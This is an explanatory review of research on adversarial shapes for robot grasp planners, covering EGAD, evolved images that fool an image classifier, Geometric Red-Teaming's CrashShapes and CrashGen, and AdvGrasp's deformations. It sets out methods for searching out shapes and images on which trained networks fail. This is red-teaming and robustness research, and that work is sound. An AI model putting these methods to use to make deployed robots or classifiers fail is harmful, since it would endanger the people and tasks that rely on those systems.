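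The search selects only for this average. Graspability determines which cell an object goes into, but hard objects have no advantage over easy ones. An object survives if its cell has room or if it looks unlike everything else. The search doesn't use a grasp planner's predictions, so it can't favour shapes that look easy to grasp but aren't. Wang and colleagues wanted subtly altered copies of existing shapes, but this search discards such copies first when they land in a full cell.

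### How much of the map filled up

Morrison and colleagues placed two existing collections on the same map as EGAD. EGAD covers 93% of it, compared with 37% for Dex-Net 2.0's meshes and 3% for YCB, a widely used set of household objects.

That last figure is the number of objects, 2,331, divided by the 2,500 places in the archive. If the other two use the same count, much of the gap comes from the size of the collections:

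| | Objects | Coverage | Most that this many objects could cover | Mean diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YCB** | 78 | 3% | 3% | 0.19 |
| **Dex-Net 2.0** | 1,497 | 37% | 60% | 0.11 |
| **EGAD** | 2,331 | 93% | 93% | 0.19 |

YCB's coverage is about as high as 78 objects allow. The figure for Dex-Net 2.0 is more informative, because its objects cluster in some cells and leave others empty. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to its many plain containers and foods, and to numerous near-identical aircraft and chairs at the complex end. Diversity supports the same conclusion. It normally falls as a collection grows, because each object has closer neighbours, yet EGAD matches YCB with 30 times as many objects.

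It is unclear whether anyone needs a planner that can handle such shapes. *GraspFactory* (2025) criticises the evolved objects as unrepresentative of real ones. *Improving Robotic Grasping Ability Through Deep Shape Generation* reports that a network learns a good grasping policy less easily from EGAD than from real-world objects, and concludes that EGAD is useful only for evaluation. But a trained policy can still handle strange shapes. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (2021), simulated hands turned EGAD objects to a target orientation more than 90% of the time.

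### The empty corners

Some cells at the extremes stayed empty. Among these, Morrison and colleagues mention those for complex objects that are easy to grasp and those for hard-to-grasp objects in the simplest column. According to a note on their project page, the highest filled cell is X25, in the second-hardest of the 25 rows.

It makes sense that complex shapes that are easy to grasp are rare, because a surface full of different bumps and hollows has little room for two broad parallel patches. The lack of simple shapes that are hard to grasp is more puzzling, since the cube with shallow pyramids and the regular tetrahedron both seem to be examples. Any two faces of a regular tetrahedron are 70.5 degrees away from parallel, while two fingers with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5 can grip faces at most 53.1 degrees from parallel.

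Geometry therefore allows such shapes, and they are missing because of how the search works. The tetrahedron's four corners are identical, so its entropy is 0, below the map's lower limit of 1. A sampler that keeps only antipodal grasps would also find almost no grasps to score on its faces. The altered cube's place on the map depends on its mesh. With a vertex only at each corner and pyramid tip, and all slopes at 10 degrees, its entropy is a little above 1. Dividing the faces finely lowers the entropy almost to 0.

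The search was very unlikely to produce the altered cube. If a cube spans 20 of the grid's 25 cells along each side, a 10-degree pyramid rises less than two cells from the edge of a face to its centre, so it becomes a low step on the grid, which smoothing then blurs. CPPNs also tend to produce symmetric shapes, and many EGAD objects are symmetric about several axes, but the altered cube has a flat face opposite each pyramid.

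The cube may not count as hard on this scale. If a plain cube has a graspability of 0.004 and the 10-degree slopes lower it by 36%, as they lower the Ferrari-Canny score of a square grip, the result is about 0.0026, which is in the 11th of 25 rows.

The gap is also narrow. Morrison and colleagues chose 49 objects for robot tests to represent a coarser 7 × 7 version of the map, and one of them, G0, comes from the simplest column and the hardest row.

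### 980 grasps on a real robot

Each of the 49 test objects has a letter for difficulty, from A to G, and a number for complexity, from 0 to 6. Morrison and colleagues 3D-printed them all, scaling each so that its smallest dimension was at most 80% of the gripper's 75 mm opening. They then used the objects to test GG-CNN (Generative Grasping Convolutional Neural Network). Unlike GQ-CNN, which scores one candidate grasp at a time, GG-CNN takes a whole depth image and outputs a grasp angle, gripper width and grasp quality for every pixel. It was trained on the Cornell Grasping Dataset, 885 images on which people had marked good and bad grasps.

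A robot arm with silicone fingertips tried to pick up each object 20 times, always with the grasp that GG-CNN rated highest. An attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the object 40 cm and held it. The robot succeeded in 58% of attempts overall, in 69% on the seven easiest objects and in 40% on the seven hardest. Each group of seven had 140 attempts, which puts the true rates at roughly 61–76% and 32–48%. So graspability, which is calculated from meshes alone, partly predicts how often a real robot guided by an unrelated network will succeed. But the robot also failed in almost a third of attempts on the easiest objects, and their shapes are unlikely to explain all of those failures.

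Results for single objects are much noisier. Twelve successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 78%. If all 49 objects had a true rate of 58%, we would still expect one or two to score 35% or less by chance, and one or two to score 80% or more. The real uncertainty may be larger still, because the robot dropped an object to randomise its position only after a success. If a failed grasp left the object where it was, the next camera image would be much the same, and GG-CNN would probably output much the same bad grasp.

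The outliers are therefore more convincing where Morrison and colleagues saw how the grasp failed. C1 and D1 did much worse than their neighbours on the map, and E0 also had a very low success rate, although all three have simple shapes. GG-CNN uses the height of the surface at the grasp's centre to calculate how far to lower the gripper, and on these objects, as on round objects between A0 and B2, the fingers stopped too high. GG-CNN also kept gripping E0, a long object with sloping sides and flat ends, across its sides, when a grasp along its length would have been stable. Morrison and colleagues suspect this came from the training data, in which people nearly always grasped long objects across the middle.

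In those cases, a good grasp existed but the planner chose another. C2 is different because few grasps are available to a gripper that approaches from directly above. Scoring each pixel more accurately would not help much with C2, but a planner that can tilt the gripper might do well.

The robot picked up other objects more often than their difficulty suggests. E5 and D6 have uneven surfaces with sharp protrusions, which make a grasp with rigid fingers unstable. The silicone fingertips moulded to the bumps and held on, so the physics calculation underestimated how easy these objects were to grasp. G3 and F5 have parts that a gripper can hold only if it opens by the right amount. GG-CNN predicts that width, and the robot picked up both objects more often than others of similar difficulty.

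Morrison and colleagues report whether each grasp succeeded, but not the quality that GG-CNN predicted for it. E0 looks like a source of false positives because GG-CNN scored the bad grasp above the good one, but it may have given both low scores. *Dex-Net 3.0* (2017), a study of suction grasps, does distinguish failures that the network predicted from overconfident ones. It uses average precision, which is high if successful grasps get higher scores than failed ones. On typical objects, the robot succeeded 82% of the time and average precision was 97%. On adversarial objects, the figures were 58% and 61%. Random scores would give an average precision about equal to the success rate, so the network's scores gave almost no warning of failure on the adversarial objects.

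### Evolution aimed at a network's confidence

Five years before EGAD, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used almost the same tools to fool an image classifier called AlexNet, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved pictures with CPPNs that took two coordinates instead of three, and used MAP-Elites to choose which pictures to keep. Their archive had one cell for each of the 1,000 categories AlexNet could recognise, such as starfish or baseball. A picture's fitness was AlexNet's confidence that it belonged to the cell's category.

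After 5,000 generations, median confidence across the categories reached 88%, similar to the figure for natural photographs, and many pictures scored above 99.99%. To a person they looked like abstract patterns. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, which they knew CPPNs could draw because visitors to a website had bred some by choosing the ones they liked. But the fitness function did not reward recognisability, so a picture needed only the features that set a category apart, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

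Evolution did much worse when it changed individual pixels instead of a CPPN, reaching a median confidence of only 22% after four times as many generations. Regular patterns evidently triggered the classifier better than noise did, which suggests that searching CPPN shapes would also be a good way to find objects that fool a grasp network.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result by how a classifier divides the space of images. It learns the boundaries between categories, and the region it assigns to baseballs can be far larger than the part that real baseballs occupy. A picture deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it barely resembles the training images. The same explanation could apply to GQ-CNN, because it also learns only to tell classes apart, two in its case, and its training images show just 1,500 objects.

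Some of the pictures fooled more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second classifier that differed only in its random starting weights, it gave the same label to 64% of the pictures, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Two networks with different designs agreed on the label for only about 20%.

They also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling pictures to the training data as a separate category. For AlexNet, this cut the median confidence that a new round of evolution could reach from 88% to 12%. For a smaller network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no lasting difference. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from the website into the new category, so its improvement came partly from learning to spot the CPPN style. A grasp network retrained on evolved shapes might likewise learn to give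 low scores to anything that looks like a CPPN object, without getting better at judging ordinary objects.

### A fitness function for false positives

For grasping, high confidence is not enough as a goal. A person can see that an abstract pattern is not a baseball, but a shape to which GQ-CNN gives a score of 0.99 may well be a plain box that any robot can lift. The search needs a second condition, that the chosen grasp fails. For a shape s that produces the depth image y, let u* be the grasp with the highest GQ-CNN score, and let F(u*, s) be the share of simulated attempts at that grasp in which the object slips or falls. A suitable fitness would be

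fitness(s) = Q(u*, y) × F(u*, s)

The product is high only if both factors are. Some made-up values illustrate this:

| | Score of the planner's best grasp | Share of attempts that fail | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box with parallel sides** | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Steep cone** | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **Shape that looks easy but slips** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A search for low graspability would select the cone. EGAD's program could run the new search with few changes. It would need to add GQ-CNN and a simulator, and keep the four objects with the highest product in each cell. The archive would show whether simple shapes can be deceptive or only highly complex ones.

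The results would depend heavily on how the search tests whether a grasp fails. Using the calculation behind GQ-CNN's training labels would reveal where the network misjudges the physics it learned from. This test would probably miss the cube with pyramids, because Dex-Net's physics gave the cube's grasps a near-certain chance of success. Those grasps would fail in a simulation of slippery, pointed fingers, but the error would then lie in the assumptions behind the labels, not in the network.

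Mahler and colleagues found that some of GQ-CNN's real-world failures occurred because the depth camera missed thin parts of an object, so the space they filled looked empty. A search that uses perfect simulated depth images would miss this problem.

A large search also collects shapes that fail only by chance. Suppose a grasp really holds 90% of the time and the program simulates it once per shape. About 20,000 of 200,000 such shapes would look like failures. If the program instead simulates each grasp six times and accepts a shape only when at most one attempt succeeds, it would accept about 11. *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies* (2026) shows that this problem occurs in practice. It collected 600 cases from simulated grasping and had three trained policies retry each one twice. All six attempts succeeded in 120 cases, and the robot lifted the object at most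 once in only 153.

Repeating the simulation does not help if the simulator itself is wrong, because an evolutionary search will exploit any consistent error. Auerbach and Bongard had a related problem with their walking creatures. Measuring fitness by how far the centre of mass moved forward favours tall bodies that fall over, so they had to write a fitness function that did not reward falling.

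Some false positives would occur however good the network was. For example, a solid box and a box hollowed out from below at one end can look identical from above. The hollowed box's centre of mass lies towards its solid end, so a grasp at the middle that holds the solid box may let the hollowed one swing loose. GQ-CNN receives the same image for both boxes and has to give them the same score. Any other network given only this image would have the same problem, so a search for weaknesses specific to GQ-CNN would have to exclude such shapes or compare several networks.

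No search published from 2020 to 2026 appears to reward both a high predicted score and a failed grasp, though several cover part of the idea. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) and its successor, *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026), optimise for a high grasp-quality score, but they design image patches rather than shapes, to draw the robot's grasp away from a human hand. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) uses algorithms related to MAP-Elites to find situations where a robot fails, but it varies the arrangement of objects and the behaviour of a simulated person. The closest is *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which deforms an object's mesh and uses a simulator to find versions on which a trained policy fails. It selects only for failure,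 regardless of the policy's confidence.

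## Can a search find small shape changes that make a trained grasp planner fail?

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel and colleagues attacked a trained planner. They slightly deformed household objects, had the planner try to pick them up in a simulator, and kept the deformations that made it fail most often. They call the shapes CrashShapes and the method GRT, after red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Morrison and colleagues, by contrast, evolved EGAD's shapes without using any grasping policy, and Wang and colleagues lowered a score calculated from physics.

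The planner was Contact-GraspNet. It takes a point cloud, the set of 3D points that depth cameras measure on an object's surface, and outputs a list of grasps, each with a full position and orientation for the gripper and a confidence score. Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* that it ranks grasps by learned plausibility rather than by whether they lift the object, which a simulator can check separately.

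If M is the original mesh, π the planner and D_θ(M) the mesh after a deformation described by the numbers θ, GRT looks for

θ* = arg min J(π, D_θ(M))

where J is the planner's success rate in simulation. The planner stays frozen during the search, so only the object changes.

### Handles, anchors and smooth bending

A mesh can have thousands of vertices, far too many to search over one by one. GRT moves only a few of them, called handle points, and keeps others, called anchor points, fixed. The rest of the surface deforms smoothly to follow the handle points.

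To find good handles, a program first picks 25 points spread over the object, favouring symmetrical pairs. It marks them on pictures of the object from four sides, then sends the pictures and the points' 3D coordinates to ChatGPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model groups the points into possible handles and describes what moving each group would do. For a bowl, it suggested widening or narrowing the rim, altering the side profile, and changing the depth. In a second prompt, the program asks the model to pick the best group, based on whether similar objects exist in the real world and whether the deformation would be a good test of a grasping policy.

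The program then works out where all the other vertices go. GRT gives every triangle of the mesh a 3 × 3 matrix, called a Jacobian, that describes how the triangle stretches and turns. Together, the matrices form a Jacobian field. Because neighbouring triangles share corners, the matrices may not fit together exactly, so the program solves a system of linear equations for the vertex positions that match them best. It then adjusts the matrices gradually until the handles reach their targets.

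For example, a strip has five segments, each 10 mm long. Its left end is fixed, and its right end is pulled out by 5 mm. Moving only the last vertex would stretch the last segment by 50% and leave the others unchanged. With a Jacobian for each segment, every segment affects the right end's position equally, so the adjustment stretches each one by 10%.

Smooth bending also avoids the roughness caused by moving single vertices. A 1 mm displacement spread over 50 mm tilts the surface by only about 1 degree, so a drop in success on a CrashShape is less likely to be an artefact of the mesh.

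The deformation method comes from APAP, an earlier mesh-editing system. APAP also has a second stage that uses an image-generating model to make the result look more natural, but Goel and colleagues left it out. That stage raised the time per deformation from 22 seconds to 10 minutes. It also distorted the connector of a USB plug about 60 times as much as the first stage did alone, even though anchor points were supposed to hold the connector in place.

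### Keeping the shapes that fail most

GRT's search is a relative of the cross-entropy method that Wang and colleagues combined with a GAN. It starts with 10 random sets of handle displacements and runs for 10 rounds:

1. Pick half of the handles in each set at random and shift them slightly.
2. Deform the mesh to match each set.
3. Let the planner try to grasp each deformed object 64 times in the simulator.
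4. Keep the sets with the lowest success rates, and copy them to fill the next round.

Changing only half of the handles at a time lets the search refine one part of a shape without losing a useful change elsewhere. The search takes half an hour to four hours per object on one graphics card.

GRT uses no gradients. It only has to identify which of 10 shapes did worst, so it also works on a planner whose internal workings are secret. A gradient would show which small change to each handle lowers success fastest, but calculating one would mean tracing the effect of every displacement through the camera images, the network and the simulated contacts. Contacts start and stop abruptly, and a grasp either holds or doesn't, so there is often no useful slope to follow. Estimating the slope by trial and error is no easier, because a success rate measured over 64 trials is typically off by about 6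 percentage points, which would hide the effect of a tiny displacement.

In each grasping trial, the simulator shifts the object by up to 2 cm in each direction and turns it by up to 45 degrees. Six depth cameras record the object from different sides, so the planner gets much more of its shape than GQ-CNN gets from a single camera. The robot carries out the highest-ranked grasp that passes some geometric checks, lifts the object, and shakes it 10 cm sideways and back. The trial counts as a failure if the object slips at any point.

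Goel and colleagues report only how often grasps succeeded, not the planner's confidence scores. Contact-GraspNet may therefore have failed on a CrashShape by choosing a bad grasp with a high score, or it may have given every grasp a low score.

### Results on 22 household objects

Goel and colleagues used 22 objects from the YCB set, excluding any that Contact-GraspNet held in fewer than 25% of trials before deformation. An object just above this low threshold was already difficult for the planner.

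GRT lowered the success rate by an average of 76.3% in relative terms, so a success rate of 80% would fall to about 19%.

The next table compares this result with other ways of choosing and moving the handles. The complexity column gives the typical increase in the entropy of angular deficits across the ten worst shapes for each object. EGAD uses the same kind of measure.

| Choice of handles | Search | Mean relative drop | Increase in complexity | Mean rounds to a 50% drop |
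|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | With selection | 76.3% | 0.041 | 7.3 |
| All candidate points | With selection | 71.4% | 0.179 | 8.9 |
| Random points | With selection | 68.4% | 0.035 | 9.0 |
| Language model | Random changes only | 65.1% | 0.030 | 10.0 |
| By hand | With selection | 63.4% | 0.050 | 9.1 |
| Random points | Random changes only | 63.3% | 0.058 | 10.0 |
| Language model | With selection, bounded | 58.3% | 0.002 | 9.2 |

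Moving random points at random, with no selection, produced a surprising 83% of the drop that the full method achieved. Handles chosen by people did no better, even with selection. The language model's choice seems to help, by about 8 percentage points over random points, but this lead is fairly uncertain with only 22 objects.

Some of the measured drop must be luck, because the figure for each object comes from the worst of about 100 candidates. If Contact-GraspNet holds an object 25% of the time and none of the deformations makes any difference, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates will score half the original rate or lower is still about two in three. For an object that the planner holds 80% of the time, the worst of 100 harmless deformations would typically show a drop of about 17%. Many slight deformations may also make the planner fail more often.

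Luck can't account for an average drop of 76%, but it can account for a good part of the drop on objects that were difficult from the start. Retesting each object's worst shape with 64 fresh trials would remove this bias. The random methods benefit from luck in the same way, so the 11-point gap between the first and fourth rows of the table is a fairer measure of what selection adds.

### How small are the changes?

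Wang and colleagues kept their altered objects similar to the originals, and a bounded variant of GRT does the same by limiting how far the handles may move on average. For M handles with displacements d₁ to d_M, it requires

(1/M) Σ ‖d_i‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a distance that the user sets. If a candidate exceeds the limit, the program shrinks all its displacements by the same factor. For example, with τ = 2 mm, four handles that each move 6 mm end up moving 2 mm. But the limit applies only to the average, so a candidate in which one handle moves 8 mm and the other three stay put would also pass.

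With this limit, the mean drop was still 58.3%. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that GRT doesn't depend on large deformations. They report that complexity increased by only 0.002, but they don't give the value of τ they used for grasping, which would make their claim easier to judge.

Complexity is a poor measure of how far a shape has changed. Widening a box from 7 to 9 cm leaves all its angles the same, so its complexity doesn't change, but a gripper that opens 8 cm can no longer close around that side. Even the unbounded figure of 0.041 is only about a quarter of the width of one cell on EGAD's map, assuming both studies calculate complexity in the same way. A large, smooth change in an object's proportions could easily produce a similar figure.

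Goel and colleagues set the standard deviation of their random steps to 0.001 for an object scaled to fit a unit cube. If this applies to the handles, as the description of the algorithm suggests, each step moves a handle on a 20 cm bottle by about 0.2 mm along each axis, and ten rounds move it roughly 1 mm in total. But the appendix gives the figure for the Jacobian field, and if that is correct, the surface could move much further.

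The size of the change matters for deciding what went wrong. A smooth change of 1 mm tilts most surfaces by only a degree or two. Two fingers can easily cope with 10 degrees at ordinary friction, so such a change should hardly affect a good grasp on a bottle. If success still collapsed, the planner must have switched to a worse grasp or been relying on a marginal one from the start. But a change of 1 or 2 cm could eliminate the good grasps altogether.

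### Do the shapes fail on real robots?

To test grasping, Goel and colleagues printed two objects from the YCB set, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, each in its original shape and as a CrashShape. A Franka arm tried to pick up each print 20 times. The arm always used Contact-GraspNet's most confident grasp, according to the project page for *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*.

Goel and colleagues also printed a USB plug and two CrashShapes of it. A different arm tried to insert each plug into a socket 40 times. The policy controlling the arm's movements was trained by trial and error. After the first tests, they trained it further on the deformed plugs, a process they call blue-teaming.

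| Printed object | Task | Original shape | CrashShape | CrashShape after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mustard bottle** | Grasping | 80% | 30% | Not tried |
| **Screwdriver** | Grasping | 90% | 35% | Not tried |
| **USB plug, first CrashShape** | Insertion | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| **USB plug, second CrashShape** | Insertion | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |

The most striking figures in the abstract of *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* are all for insertion, not for a grasp planner. They are the fall from 90% to 22.5%, the recovery to 90%, and the gain of up to 60 percentage points from further training, which was measured in simulation.

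The grasping results are smaller but still convincing. With 20 attempts per print, the true success rate for the bottle is probably between 58% and 92% in its original shape and between 15% and 52% after deformation. For the screwdriver, the ranges are 70–97% and 18–57%. The two ranges don't overlap for either object. These attempts also took place after the search had ended, so picking the worst of 100 simulated results didn't bias them.

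In the physical tests, the robot also tried to lift plain prints of the same two objects, so smooth plastic and poor aim can't explain the whole drop in success. The 13% success rate on the Berkeley group's adversarial cubes and cuboctahedra had no such comparison. If the deformation left little margin for error, poor aim or low friction could still matter more on the deformed shapes than on the plain ones, as they would on the cube with pyramids.

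Photographs of the tests show a badly placed grasp on the deformed screwdriver and a bottle slipping from the gripper. The badly placed grasp suggests that the planner failed. The planner may also have caused the slip, but it may be that no firm grasp is possible on the new bottle. Two objects are too few to show how the other 20 would do, and Goel and colleagues don't say how they chose the two.

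### What recovery after further training shows

The insertion tests help to show whether a robot fails because its gripper can't handle a shape or because of its policy. If a robot fails with a plug, then succeeds after further training with the same gripper and plug, the gripper could always handle the plug, so the original failures came from the policy.

The deformed plugs might have failed simply because they no longer fitted the socket. In *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026), Ma warns that standard ways of varying shapes often distort the surfaces a task depends on, so that parts no longer fit or would have to pass through each other. A search that rewards failure would readily produce such distortions. Goel and colleagues tried to prevent them by placing anchor points densely over the connector, and a 90% success rate after training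 confirms that the first deformed plug could still go into the socket.

The policy in the real insertion tests received 24 numbers describing the arm's joints, the gripper's position and the target, but no information about the plug's shape. It had learned movements that suited the original plug, and a deformed plug could turn in the gripper when it touched the socket. This failure differs from that of a grasp planner that has data about an object's shape but chooses a bad grasp. Further training taught the policy movements that worked despite the new shape.

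Goel and colleagues trained a separate copy of the policy for each deformed plug, always including the original plug in the training. In simulation, success on the two deformed plugs rose from 25% to 87.8% and from 45% to 93.8%. They report that performance on the original plug was preserved. That is true of the copy trained on the second deformed plug, but the copy trained on the first fell from 96% to 87.5% on the original in simulation. With 128 trials for each figure, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the first copy probably did get worse at handling the original plug.

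A second insertion policy, which did receive a point cloud, trained on five deformed plugs together. Its average success on them rose from 31.3% to 81.3%, but one plug may have stayed hard to insert. If four plugs reached 95%, for example, the fifth would be at only about 27%.

Goel and colleagues also ran GRT on a policy that opens drawers and measured how far it pulled the drawer out. Deforming the furniture cut this distance by up to 98.9% on average, or by 44.7% when changes to the handles were limited. They didn't test these shapes on a real robot or train the policy on them.

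Retraining a planner on a deformed shape can show that the shape is graspable, but it can't prove that the shape is impossible to hold, because a planner that still fails might have had too little training or too small a network. In the 2025 work's grasping experiments, Contact-GraspNet wasn't retrained on the deformed bottle or screwdriver, so the results don't show whether it could have learned to grasp them.

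Anchor points don't stop a search from removing an object's good grasps either. On a plug, the connector must keep its shape, and the handles can go elsewhere. But when an object has to be grasped, the surfaces that matter are the ones the fingers press on, and the language model selects handles there to challenge a grasping policy. The search can therefore deform those surfaces without breaking any of GRT's rules.

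The robot lifted the deformed bottle in 6 of 20 attempts and the screwdriver in 7, so neither shape is impossible to hold. But these successes don't show that either shape has a reliable grasp, because an unreliable grasp sometimes holds. One could check by replaying each successful grasp 64 times in the simulator with small errors in position. If one of them held 60 times, the shape would have a good grasp that the planner usually missed. If the best held only 25 times, there would be much stronger evidence that the shape itself is hard to grasp, though a wider search might still find a better grasp.

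Contact-GraspNet probably misses many good grasps on ordinary objects. In simulation, Unni Krishnan and colleagues raised success on unseen objects from 55% with Contact-GraspNet to 83% with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on whether its grasps lift the object. If both used the same gripper, the gap suggests that better grasps were available even on undeformed objects. A small deformation could plausibly make the planner choose a poor grasp instead of a decent one while the object remained easy to hold.

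### CrashGen: deformations in seconds

Retraining a grasp planner properly requires deformed versions of many objects, and GRT is too slow to produce them. It takes half an hour to four hours per object, so 1,000 objects would take one graphics card between three weeks and almost six months.

Goel's thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026), therefore introduces CrashGen, a diffusion model trained on the deformations that GRT had already found. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step until something like its training data remains. Within seconds, CrashGen takes the point cloud of a new object and produces the settings for a deformation that is likely to cause failure, and the Jacobian-field method applies them to the mesh.

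CrashGen produced versions that caused failures in the simulator for over 80% of objects that it had not seen in training. The weaknesses must follow some pattern, because a model trained on other objects could not predict quirks unique to each new one. The pattern could come from the planner, such as a habit of gripping bottles at a certain height, or from the mechanics of grasping, such as the difficulty of closing the fingers around a wider part. CrashGen would learn either one equally well. Random deformations already caused large drops on the YCB objects, so the 80% figure would be more informative alongside the failure rate for random changes of the same size.

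Goel then trained Contact-GraspNet further on a mix of original objects and CrashGen's versions. This improved grasp success on unseen objects by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a real robot, compared with further training on the originals alone.

Both gains are probably in percentage points, but the wording is ambiguous because the thesis abstract uses "%" for them and "percentage points" for the 60-point gain on insertion. If the comparison copy succeeded 60% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 90%, while a relative gain of 30% would bring it to 78%. Both figures are given as "up to", so they are the best of several results.

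In either case, Contact-GraspNet had been missing grasps that the gripper could carry out, and training on deformed objects helped it find some of them. The comparison with the second copy rules out extra training as the cause, but not the greater variety of shapes. A copy trained on randomly deformed objects would show whether shapes chosen for causing failure improve the planner more than other new shapes do.

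The gain is also an average across unseen objects, so it doesn't show how much the planner improved on individual CrashShapes. Average success can rise by 30 percentage points while some of the deformed objects remain as hard as before. Checking this would require testing the retrained planner on each shape separately, then searching by brute force for good grasps on the shapes it still fails to hold.

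Another way to show that a deformed shape can still be grasped, without retraining anything, is to try it with a different planner. Goel and colleagues ran the grasping search against Contact-GraspNet alone and didn't try the resulting shapes with a second planner. If another planner with the same gripper lifted the deformed mustard bottle in 18 of 20 attempts, the bottle would clearly have a good grasp.

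## Can a familiar object be reshaped so that a good grasp no longer holds?

When Contact-GraspNet failed on a CrashShape, the shape may have had no good grasp left, or the planner may have failed to find one. *AdvGrasp* removes the planner's choice of grasp by starting with a household object and one grasp that works, then deforming the object while keeping that grasp fixed.

The researchers chose a physical attack because changing an image, even by a single pixel, can lower a network's score for a grasp without making the grasp itself worse. Some robots also don't use a network to rate grasps.

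### Two scores to lower

The first score is lift capability, which compares an object's weight with the squeezing needed to hold it up:

LC = max ‖w_gravity‖ / ‖F⊥‖, over all finger forces that balance gravity

Here w_gravity is the wrench that gravity exerts, and F⊥ is the perpendicular force of the fingers. The maximum corresponds to the weakest squeeze that holds the object. If LC is 0.5 and F⊥ is the sum of the finger forces, the fingers must apply a total force of twice the object's weight.

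The second score, grasp stability, is the Ferrari-Canny score ε, the distance from the origin to the hull of contact wrenches. Ferrari and Canny first define a local quality for one direction of disturbance, then take the local quality in the worst direction as the quality of the grasp. Lift capability is the local quality for gravity. In the earlier flat example of a square, lift capability is 0.5 if gravity pulls along the gripped sides, and stability is 1/3.

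Tilting the gripped surfaces can lower both scores, but for lifting, the direction of the tilt matters. Suppose two fingers hold an object whose sides both lean by an angle θ, so that it narrows towards the top. Each finger then pushes slightly downwards, and

LC = sin(φ − θ) / cos φ, where φ = arctan(μ)

*AdvGrasp* uses μ = 0.6, which makes φ 31 degrees. With vertical sides, each finger must press with 8.2 N to lift 1 kg. If the sides lean by 10 degrees so that the object narrows towards the top, this rises to 11.8 N. If it widens towards the top by the same angle, the fingers partly support it from below, and each needs to press with only 6.4 N.

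A deformation can also move the centre of mass away from the line between the fingertips, so that gravity exerts a torque around that line. For a 1 kg object, a shift of 10 mm produces a torque of about 0.1 newton-metres, which only the fingertips' resistance to spin can balance. The simulations let each finger resist a torque of up to 0.3 times its perpendicular force. If the 0.3 is in metres, a finger pressing with 10 N could resist 3 newton-metres, whereas a flat pad 2 cm across with the same force and friction would resist about 0.04 newton-metres. In that case, the simulations would greatly understate how easily an off-centre object swings.

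### Deforming the object with a cage

The full search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

LC + λ₁ GS + λ₂ Lap, with λ₁ = 10,000 and λ₂ = 50

GS is grasp stability, and Lap is a penalty for rough surfaces. To calculate the penalty, the program measures how far each vertex of the mesh lies from the average position of its neighbours, squares that distance, and adds up the results. A broad, smooth bulge adds much less to the penalty than a single vertex that sticks out of a flat face. The penalty therefore keeps the surface smooth without directly limiting how far it moves from the original.

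λ₁ is large, probably because stability values are tiny. If stability were around 0.002, the value that separates good from bad grasps in Dex-Net 2.0, the stability term would add 20 to the sum, while lift capability on vertical sides is only 0.6. The search could then accept a shape that is easier to lift even with a small loss of stability.

The program deforms the object by enclosing it in a box-shaped cage with a grid of control points on each face. When a control point moves, every vertex inside follows by a certain fraction of the movement, so a vertex with a weight of 0.3 moves 0.6 mm when the control point moves 2 mm. The grid spacing starts at 0.04, presumably in metres, and halves after each of five rounds. A cage 8 cm wide has 26 control points in the first round and 6,146 in the last. The early rounds can change the object's proportions, and the later ones can tilt small patches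 of its surface.

The search uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the result worse. In the standard version, it accepts a change that raises the objective by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where the temperature T falls as the search goes on. *AdvGrasp* starts at T = 1,000 and multiplies T by 0.98 until it reaches 0.00001, which takes about 900 steps. At the start, the search accepts a change that raises the objective by 1 in 99.9% of cases. By the time T is 0.1, it almost never does. This helps it to escape from shapes that no single small change can improve.

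The researchers report that the deformations are small and meet the usual standard of imperceptibility "to some extent". The changes are concentrated near the contact points.

### Twenty objects, before and after

The test set, AdvGrasp-20, contains 20 objects such as a cracker box, a banana and a toy airplane. Each object has five two-finger grasps from Dex-Net 2.0 and five grasps from each of two learned planners, GraspNet (two-finger) and GenDexGrasp (three-finger). The researchers describe the Dex-Net grasps as analytic, so those grasps probably come from Dex-Net's physics calculation rather than from GQ-CNN. The researchers tried every grasp in the PyBullet simulator and kept only those that lifted the object.

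They then measured each grasp in three ways. An object counts as slipping if it moves more than 2 cm or turns more than 10 degrees.

- **Minimum force:** The gripper holds a 1 kg object with 50 N and loosens its grip by 0.2 N at a time until the object slips.
- **Maximum mass:** Each finger presses with 50 N, and the object gets heavier by 0.1 kg at a time, starting from 1 kg, until it slips.
- **Maximum disturbance:** The gripper holds a 1 kg object with up to 50 N per finger while the simulator pushes it for 0.008 seconds in each of 50 directions. The push grows by 1 N at a time until the object slips in at least one direction.

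The table shows some of the two-finger results before and after the combined attack.

| Object | Minimum force (N) | Maximum mass (kg) | Maximum disturbance (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strawberry** | 8.3 → 33.2 | 4.3 → 4.1 | 41 → 31 |
| **Knife** | 9.9 → 39.9 | 4.0 → 3.5 | 33 → 10 |
| **Tomato soup can** | 16.2 → 32.0 | 3.7 → 3.3 | 33 → 24 |
| **Mouse** | 20.7 → 25.4 | 3.6 → 1.9 | 25 → 1 |
| **Camel** | 15.5 → 9.7 | 4.0 → 3.9 | 37 → 40 |
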